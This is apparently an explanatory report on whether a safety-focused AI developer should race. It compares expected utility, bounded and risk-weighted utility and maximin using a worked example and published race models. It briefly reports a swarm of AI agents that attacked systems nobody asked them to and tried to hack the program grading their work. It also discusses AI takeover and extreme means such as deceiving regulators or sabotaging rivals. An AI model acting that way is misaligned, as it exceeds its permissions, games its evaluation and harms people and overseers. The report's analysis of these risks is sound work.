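# Whether a safety-focused AI developer should race: expected utility, risk weighting, bounded utility and maximin compared

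## Why a developer worried about AI risk might race anyway

An AI race is a contest among companies or countries to build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone else does. Some participants think the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported the warning and noted that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

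People who believe this and build AI anyway mostly say that otherwise a rival would build it less carefully. A developer in that position can race or hold back. Racing means developing AI as fast as needed to reach the most powerful systems before rivals do. Holding back means developing more slowly than one could and accepting a smaller chance of being first. The right choice depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how anyone ought to choose when the outcomes are uncertain and one of them is irreversible. Decision theory, a field that philosophers share with economists and statisticians, studies how to choose under uncertainty.

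### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the case for racing runs like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Whoever builds it first will shape how it turns out.
3. We are safer than the others who might be first.
4. So we should be first.

The argument for racing relies heavily on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. Without that claim, the alternative to building the technology is a world that doesn't have it, and a developer who sees even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would need an extraordinary reason to go ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the claim, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find worth building. A defender of racing can concede this, since the argument needs only a good chance that someone else would build powerful AI if this developer didn't. Karpf's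 point has more force against the assumption that AI would come just as *soon*. Laws and the conduct of leading companies both affect the date, and a developer that races helps make it earlier.

Racing also makes sense only if being first matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it would mean for the United States or China to lead in AI, including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The same questions apply to companies. If the runner-up has an equally strong system a month later, being first may change little unless the winner uses that month to stop the runner-up, which would be an alarming plan for a company.

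As for being safer than the others, the claim is purely comparative. A developer could think itself quite likely to cause a catastrophe and still satisfy it, so long as it thought its rivals slightly likelier to. (Developers can also be sincere about their own relative safety and wrong.)

Even if we grant all of this, the conclusion doesn't follow. It depends on how much safer the developer is than its rivals, how much racing would raise its chance of being first, and whether the hurry itself makes AI more dangerous. The four lines above also contain no method for weighing a somewhat smaller chance of a catastrophe caused by a rival against a catastrophe caused by the developer.

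### The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

The argument is older than the current generation of AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The proposal that followed became OpenAI. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages made public largely through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

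That message contains both the premise that AI is coming anyway and the claim that being first matters. The claim to be the safer developer came over the next few months. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a nonprofit foundation should own the technology. In November, in an email that OpenAI itself has since published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk added the fear of a rival. By February 2016 he was writing that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news".

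These are private messages in which the founders had only each other to impress, so they are decent evidence that the founders believed the argument. They contain very little about whether Google really was the more dangerous builder, beyond Musk's alarm at what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Not everyone at OpenAI was thinking in terms of a single winner. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker, saying that many AI systems of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That is a reason to spread AI widely, and it is hard to reconcile with a plan to build advanced AI first.

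A group of OpenAI researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the new company gave different public reasons for its work. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mainly argues that people who care about safety need to work with models at or near the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, because the worst safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. This argument supports keeping up with other developers, but not obviously trying to beat them. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and it described holding back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research before offering it to the public. If making advanced AI safe turned out to be impossible, the company wrote, its job would be to warn people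 and help bring development to a halt.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make the comparison with rivals much plainer in *Claude's Constitution*, a later document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. They describe the company's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others. They add that a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. So the bet is explicitly a second-best choice, and any justification for it depends on what others are doing.

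Musk has come to see the founding of OpenAI as a mistake of this kind. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) relays an interview in which he said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow down. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he founded a competitor to both companies and took OpenAI's chief executive to court. But it is undisputed that OpenAI was founded so that Google would not be first, and that people who had left OpenAI then founded Anthropic.

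### Amodei's position in late 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI developers to slow down. Amodei described a familiar dilemma: not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but building it too fast is reckless. He had changed his mind about speed partly because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. He was also shaken by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage.

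His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately and unilaterally. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits that slow progress without halting it. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, to the extent that anyone can verify one. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably.

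In the essay, Amodei says he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety work. If so, moving faster reduces safety, and a careful developer that hurries gives up some of the carefulness that was its reason for wanting to win. The plan is meant to avoid this by having everyone slow down together, so that no developer falls behind by taking time for safety.

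The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared in November and addressed the charge of racing. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to demonstrate that responsible practices are workable and then let market pressure push rivals into copying them. He denies that it is a hurry to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. In hiring, for example, when a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks that person to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

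The four-line argument relies on a careful developer taking the place a careless one would have had, whereas the Race to the Top makes the world safer by making the careless developer less careless, and who finishes first matters less. If the hiring story is typical, Anthropic could do good without winning, but the story is one executive's account of his own company's influence, so it calls for some caution.

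But Amodei admits to "a real tension": a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, and its lead also accelerates the field. He says in a note that a company that doesn't lead can still have some influence, but less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one to the top, and draws its rivals into both. He considers this a poor trade because Anthropic could set an example from second place and because he thinks its standards are still badly inadequate. The disagreement depends on how much extra good a leader's example does and how much extra acceleration its lead causes, and neither writer measures either effect.

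Amodei holds that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he writes, it would stop. His first reason applies the original argument to countries instead of companies. Amodei accepts much of the reasoning that leads people to race, but it would be unfair to call him an advocate of racing in the sense defined above, since he is publicly asking for collective limits on speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly interprets the company's share filing to mean that, beyond admitting evaluators, Anthropic will not slow down alone.

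### Probability, utility and decision rules

Amodei says the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers do, and he objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Decision theory can represent this dependence because it gives each option its own possible outcomes and probabilities, so racing and holding back can carry different chances of catastrophe.

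A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) that expresses how likely an outcome is. A utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. Its scale is partly conventional, like a temperature scale. If catastrophe scores 0 and some very good future scores 1, an outcome halfway between them in value scores 0.5. Here utility has to measure how good an outcome is for humanity. A company that used its own profits as the measure might race for reasons unrelated to the argument above.

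A decision rule ranks options using their possible outcomes and whatever the chooser knows about the probabilities. Someone drawing a ball from an urn with fifty red balls and fifty black ones faces a known risk, since the chance of red is one half. If she doesn't know the mixture, she can still name a probability, but she'd have trouble defending it against someone who named another. When no single set of probabilities is justified, the chooser faces deep uncertainty. The danger from advanced AI looks much more like the second urn, because we have no record of past civilizations that built it. In 2023, Anthropic thought that making AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and declined to bet on one scenario.

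Amodei's 10% to 25% is a personal judgment of this sort. It is also a single range for AI as a whole, whereas the argument for racing depends on the difference between the chance of catastrophe if this developer is first and the chance if a rival is. A developer could accept an overall estimate of 25%, or 2%, and still not know whether to race.

This report compares four approaches to the choice. Under expected utility, the developer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Bounded utility keeps that calculation but limits how much utility any outcome can have, however good it is. Risk-weighted expected utility gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. Under maximin, the developer picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities.

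These decision rules can disagree sharply about a catastrophic gamble, an option that accepts a substantial chance of catastrophe for a chance of a very good outcome. Racing may be such a gamble. If so much depends on who is first, a developer might also have reason to do more than work fast, since deceiving regulators, sabotaging a rival's computers or seizing power outright might help it win. These are extreme means, normally forbidden acts done to secure a good outcome, and the four-line argument doesn't rule them out. Which of the rules license a catastrophic gamble or extreme means? What does each recommend to a developer that wrongly believes it is safer than its rivals?

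## Setting out the options, outcomes and probabilities

Decision theorists usually begin by putting a choice into a table, with the options as columns and the possible outcomes as rows. Each cell gives the probability of that outcome if the chooser takes that option, and each outcome has a utility. Much of the disagreement about racing is about what belongs in the table, before anyone applies a decision rule.

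### The worked example

Suppose a developer that considers itself careful faces one rival. Real developers face several, so "the rival" here means whichever of them would be first if the developer were not. The developer has a 0.5 chance of being first if it races and a 0.1 chance if it holds back.

The developer's own risk, x, is the chance of catastrophe if it is first. The rival's risk, y, is the chance of catastrophe if the rival is first. Suppose x is 0.10 and y is 0.30 before counting any danger that racing adds. Racing adds d = 0.05 to both, since hurry can cut into safety work at both companies. A safe win for the developer scores 1, a safe win for the rival scores v = 0.8, and catastrophe scores 0. Setting v at 0.8 means the developer expects the rival to do most of the good that the developer would have done.

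These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates of the real danger.

| Outcome | Utility | If the developer races | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first, no catastrophe | 1 | 42.5% | 9% |
| Rival first, no catastrophe | 0.8 | 32.5% | 63% |
| Developer first, catastrophe | 0 | 7.5% | 1% |
| Rival first, catastrophe | 0 | 17.5% | 27% |

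The last two rows add up to the chance of catastrophe:

- Racing: 0.5 × (0.10 + 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.075 + 0.175 = 0.25
- Holding back: 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28

So humanity faces a 25% chance of catastrophe if the developer races and a 28% chance if it holds back. Racing makes the developer seven and a half times as likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the total risk still falls because the rival becomes much less likely to cause one.

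### When racing lowers the chance of catastrophe

Racing moves 0.4 of probability from the rival's win to the developer's. That helps in proportion to the developer's relative safety, y − x, which is 0.20 here, so the move takes 0.4 × 0.20 = 8 percentage points off the chance of catastrophe. The hurry puts 5 points back on, whoever wins. Racing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only if

0.4 × (y − x) > d.

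If the only aim is to make catastrophe less likely, then with y at 0.30 and d at 0.05, racing is the better option only when x is below 0.175. At this break-even own risk of 17.5%, both options carry a 28.75% chance of catastrophe.

Being safer than the rival is therefore not enough for racing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. If the developer's own risk is 20% and the rival's is 30%, racing raises the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 30%. If the rival's risk were below 12.5%, with the other numbers unchanged, even a developer with no risk of its own would increase that chance by racing.

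The risk from racing should be compared with the risk if the developer holds back, but people often compare it with a safe world instead. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". In the example, racing is a gamble, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, but holding back leaves humanity with a 28% chance, so someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would race. Coxon's charge would be much stronger against a developer whose own risk was above the break-even level, or one that could have brought about a safer world some other way.

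In the example, racing reduces the risk by 3 percentage points. Enthusiasts for racing make the opposite mistake when they compare the developer's 10% with the rival's 30% and conclude that racing removes 20 points of risk. That would be true if racing guaranteed first place, holding back guaranteed losing, and hurrying added no risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general rule of thumb for doing good, which he called Maxipok. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* traces the rule to Bostrom's argument that someone who wants the greatest total well-being and is neutral about risk should put reducing existential risk before everything else.

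Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objects to Maxipok with an example in which a strong world government cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but locks in authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favors the world government, even though, if a good future is worth 1, the status quo is worth 0.99 on average and the world government 0.95. Maxipok has the same problem in the worked example, because the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 28% whatever v is. It is useful for checking whether racing makes the world safer, but not for deciding whether racing is worthwhile, since it treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good.

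### Outcomes worse than extinction

The example gives every catastrophe a score of 0, though the word covers very different outcomes. One is an AI takeover, which Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, described in a November 2026 lecture. In his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover that everyone survived would still count, because it would end human self-determination.

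Some futures of this kind might be better than extinction, but others could be far worse, for instance if they contained suffering on a huge scale that nobody could end. Anyone who measures a future by its pleasure minus its pain must allow for negative totals. The philosophy paper *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* examines what that implies for people who want to maximize the expected goodness of the far future.

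If extinction scores 0, a worse future needs a negative score. Suppose one catastrophe in ten scored −5 and the rest scored 0. The average catastrophe would then score −0.5, and a developer that used 0 would understate what it stood to lose. A terrible future can also follow a "safe" win if the winner uses obedient AI to rule permanently, so v could be negative too. The example keeps catastrophe at 0 for simplicity, but a real developer shouldn't, particularly if it suspects that one option makes the worst futures more likely.

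### Rivals who react

The table gives the rival a risk of 30% when the developer holds back, on the assumption that the rival's behaviour would not change. But the rival might feel less pressure and take more care. If this reduced its risk to 25%, holding back would carry a 23.5% chance of catastrophe and would beat racing. Holding back would be the better option at any rival risk below about 26.7%.

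The rival can also respond to racing by racing harder, and a developer that ignores this will overestimate what racing achieves. If the rival's response left the developer with a 0.2 chance of being first instead of 0.5, racing would carry a 31% chance of catastrophe. Racing reduces the chance of catastrophe only if it raises the developer's chance of being first above 0.35.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Their signatures are evidence that companies watch one another's speed. It remains unclear whether one company's restraint would ease the pressure on its rivals or give them a chance to get ahead, and the effect could differ from rival to rival.

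### More than two options

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing all frontier AI development, rather than asking their employers to stop. Framing the choice as racing or holding back leaves out this third option.

The idea of coordinating is almost as old as the companies. Alexander retells a *New Yorker* story about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?" Anthropic has since taken up a version of the proposal. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that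 the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

Individual researchers could act together as well. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge by staff across the leading laboratories to walk out together once a trigger condition occurs. Such conditional offers are attractive because whoever makes one gives up little if nobody accepts. Suppose the developer in the example offers to slow down if the rival does too, with a 20% chance that the rival agrees and a 10% chance of catastrophe under the agreement. If the rival refuses, the developer races. The overall chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.22, which beats both of the original options. (This assumes that negotiating costs the developer no time and that the rival keeps its word, so real offers would do somewhat worse.)

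A developer could also slow down only some of its work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. He argues for this partly because he distrusts the option, which many people take for granted, of racing now and slowing down near the end. By then, he argues, a rival could steal the models or the methods and race ahead, so the developer might find it too risky to slow down. A plan that the developer won't be able to carry out doesn't belong in the table, even if its numbers look good.

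### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known figures on the danger come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the project asked four versions of a question about extinction or something similar in 2023. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, more than half of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

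Researchers who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer such a survey. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano supposed, for illustration, that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. If so, the roughly 40% of respondents who gave extinction a 10% chance would represent about 18% of the field. Even after that large correction, nearly one researcher in five would still hold a very alarming view.

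O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London study. When respondents described their worries in their own words, extinction was not their main concern, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains. This result and the previous one look quite different but are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still write about something more immediate when asked what worries them.

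Staff at the leading companies have also given estimates. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Estimates vary more outside the big companies. Alexander cites 10% to 50% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and about 80% from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he isn't worried.

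Christiano's estimates are among the most recent and depend explicitly on what developers do. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. In the Toronto lecture that Wells attended, he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Greenblatt's estimates (2025, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*) depend even more on what developers do, running from 7% under the most serious safety effort to 75% with almost none, which covers most of the range between the experts.

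Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things. Hubinger's is about everyone dying within ten years, Christiano's is about a takeover that people might survive, and the survey's has no comparable deadline. Like Amodei's range, they are personal judgments. They still support the claim that many well-informed people consider the danger substantial, so a table with a zero in the catastrophe rows is hard to defend.

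*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a September 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. A country or company can't use a threshold for the overall danger to decide whether to race, because holding back may be just as dangerous. Adding ten points to both x and y in the worked example gives 35% for racing and 38% for holding back, which leaves the difference at 3 points.

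Almost nobody publishes an estimate of the gap between the two risks. Two developers might agree that holding back would leave a 25% chance of catastrophe but disagree about that gap. One thinks it is as risky as its rival, so x and y are both 25%, and racing would raise the chance to 30%. The other puts its own risk at 10%, which makes the rival's about 26.7%, and racing would lower the chance to about 23.3%. Both could give the same answer to a survey about the chance of catastrophe, even though the first has good reason to hold back and the second has good reason to race.

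## Estimating how racing changes the danger

The worked example assumes that hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows the real figure, which depends on how much safety work the hurry displaces and on how rivals respond. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races to study both questions. Modelers choose the payoffs themselves, so a real developer can't take the figures for its own table from their results, but the models make it easier to see what would have to be true for racing to help.

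### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

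A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Musk's early fear of a DeepMind victory was partly enmity in this sense, because it was about who would end up in charge. The worked example's v equals 1 − e, so a developer with v = 0.8 has an enmity of 0.2.

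The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

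s = μ / (e × n),

and if that comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With μ at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The zeros offer limited reassurance because they come from setting μ to 1. A low μ means that cutting corners matters more than talent, and if μ were 0.2, even two teams with an enmity of 0.2 would face a 50% chance of disaster.

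Surprisingly, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team race with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% if both teams' capabilities are public. A team that knows it is strong takes more precautions because it can do so and still have a good chance of winning. When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead.

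All these teams have the same values, so the safest team is the one with the most slack. A real developer may be safer than its rivals for the same reason, and if so, its safety advantage will shrink as they catch up. For x, it needs to estimate its risk with a rival close behind, which could be much higher than its risk today.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of competitors affects the danger. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. The first firm to reach AGI gets a large prize, but doom hurts every firm,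 whichever one causes it.

In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway. In an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from doom whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

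A firm in this position is reasoning coherently, and it can also ask for regulation without hypocrisy. Bueno de Mesquita points out that common rules would relieve the firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm might also do some good alone. If it can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors' best response in the model is to slow down too. In the worked example, holding back became the better option when competitors slowed down enough in response.

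More rivals may not always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which players choose how far to push an activity that destroys them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. All the players end up at the same level of activity, even if some care much less than others about winning, and the most reckless player determines which levels can last. This suggests that a developer cannot rely on its milder ambitions to keep it careful.

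Competition can also delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, and sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiments.

### How a shared catastrophe cancels out

The bleakest result comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader collects a prize, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. In the winner-takes-all version, the follower gets nothing from a safe AGI but suffers just as much from an unsafe one. Their expected payoffs are:

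- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Subtract the second from the first, and the advantage of leading is

πV − I.

The catastrophe has disappeared. A player would rather lead than follow whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible D is.

But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each player prefers leading once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 26.25. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 51.25 but leaves the lower limit at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any player from racing.

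An unselfish developer that counts the deaths of everyone on Earth will use an enormous D, but it cancels just as a small one does. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war deters it more. The follower in an AGI race can't expect to survive by holding back.

The algebra is right, but it relies on the follower facing exactly the same chance of catastrophe as the leader. In the worked example, racing changes the chance of catastrophe by

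d − 0.4 × (y − x),

and the badness of catastrophe drops out of the decision only if this comes to zero. It does so if the two developers are equally risky and hurrying adds no danger. If they are equally risky but hurrying adds 5 points, racing carries an extra expected loss of 0.05 × D, and a worse catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back. Tan does assume that AGI becomes safer with more research time. But he compares leading with following at the same moment, so the comparison gives no credit for the safety that both players would gain by waiting.

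He also considers a player that believes it is safer than its rival. The catastrophe then affects the comparison again, through a "saviour premium" equal to D times the difference in safety. If the risks are 10% and 30% and D is 100, the premium is 20, far more than the deployment cost of 1. This player would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the rival from deploying one.

Tan calls this a trap, since the people who most fear catastrophe and least trust their rivals have the strongest reason to race. It is only a trap, however, if they are wrong about their relative safety or have overlooked the danger that the hurry adds. (Two rivals can't both be the safer one, though they can easily both believe it.)

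One of Tan's remedies is a windfall clause, an agreement that the winner will share its gains. If the players split the prize equally, neither gains by going first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which losing is less bad for a player that still shares in the winnings.

### When a pause serves self-interest

In Tan's comparison, somebody else deploys AGI if the developer is the follower. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, instead compares deploying AGI with nobody deploying it, so the catastrophe doesn't cancel out. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. People often describe the AI race this way, with building as the defection.

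Let winning be worth W, losing −W and doom −D, with both sides getting 0 if nobody builds. Let q be the chance of doom if anyone does. A side that builds while the other pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is less than W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range. Above the limit, each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to build if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for rabbits if they don't trust one another. Mutual restraint is then stable once both sides are confident that it will hold, a confidence they could never have in a prisoner's dilemma.

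*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. The model also includes one state's lead over the other and how unpredictable the race is.

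For evenly matched states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does, and above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. So self-interest alone should lead a government to stop unilaterally if it considers extinction ten times as bad as victory is good. When the race is less predictable, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

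This result depends heavily on what the model assumes about pausing. A state that pauses is perfectly safe and still wins about 18% of the time against an evenly matched racer. If it races, it becomes exactly as dangerous as its rival. A careful state that races therefore loses its entire safety advantage, whereas the developer in the worked example keeps a 20-point advantage however hard it races. If the truth is closer to the model's assumption, the argument for racing fails, because a careful developer that raced and won would be about as dangerous as its rival.

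Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model also simplifies by treating each state as a single rational agent that chooses once and cannot react to the others. They think the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing polls, open letters and the spread of government AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence that any government puts C above 8.9.

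### Whether racing provokes racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest, and the rival's reaction is central to their argument. They start from a standard prisoner's dilemma. If neither side races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this last payoff to 1 after arguing that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit.

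One of their reasons is that much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Another is that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Both are plausible explanations for d. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, partly because rivals may be able to steal its models.

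Cutting the payoff from 2 to 1 doesn't change the best reply, since 1 is still more than 0, so racing would remain the better choice if the rival's behavior were fixed. The argument for restraint therefore depends on racing making the rival more likely to race. On the revised payoffs, restraint is better if racing would raise the probability that the rival races by more than about 33 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 90%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, so this threshold is only an illustration. They are unsure what a country should do if its opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

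How much a rival responds may depend on what it can see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm is still advancing, there is a risk of a disaster that ruins both. A firm that stops can keep earning from what it has already built.

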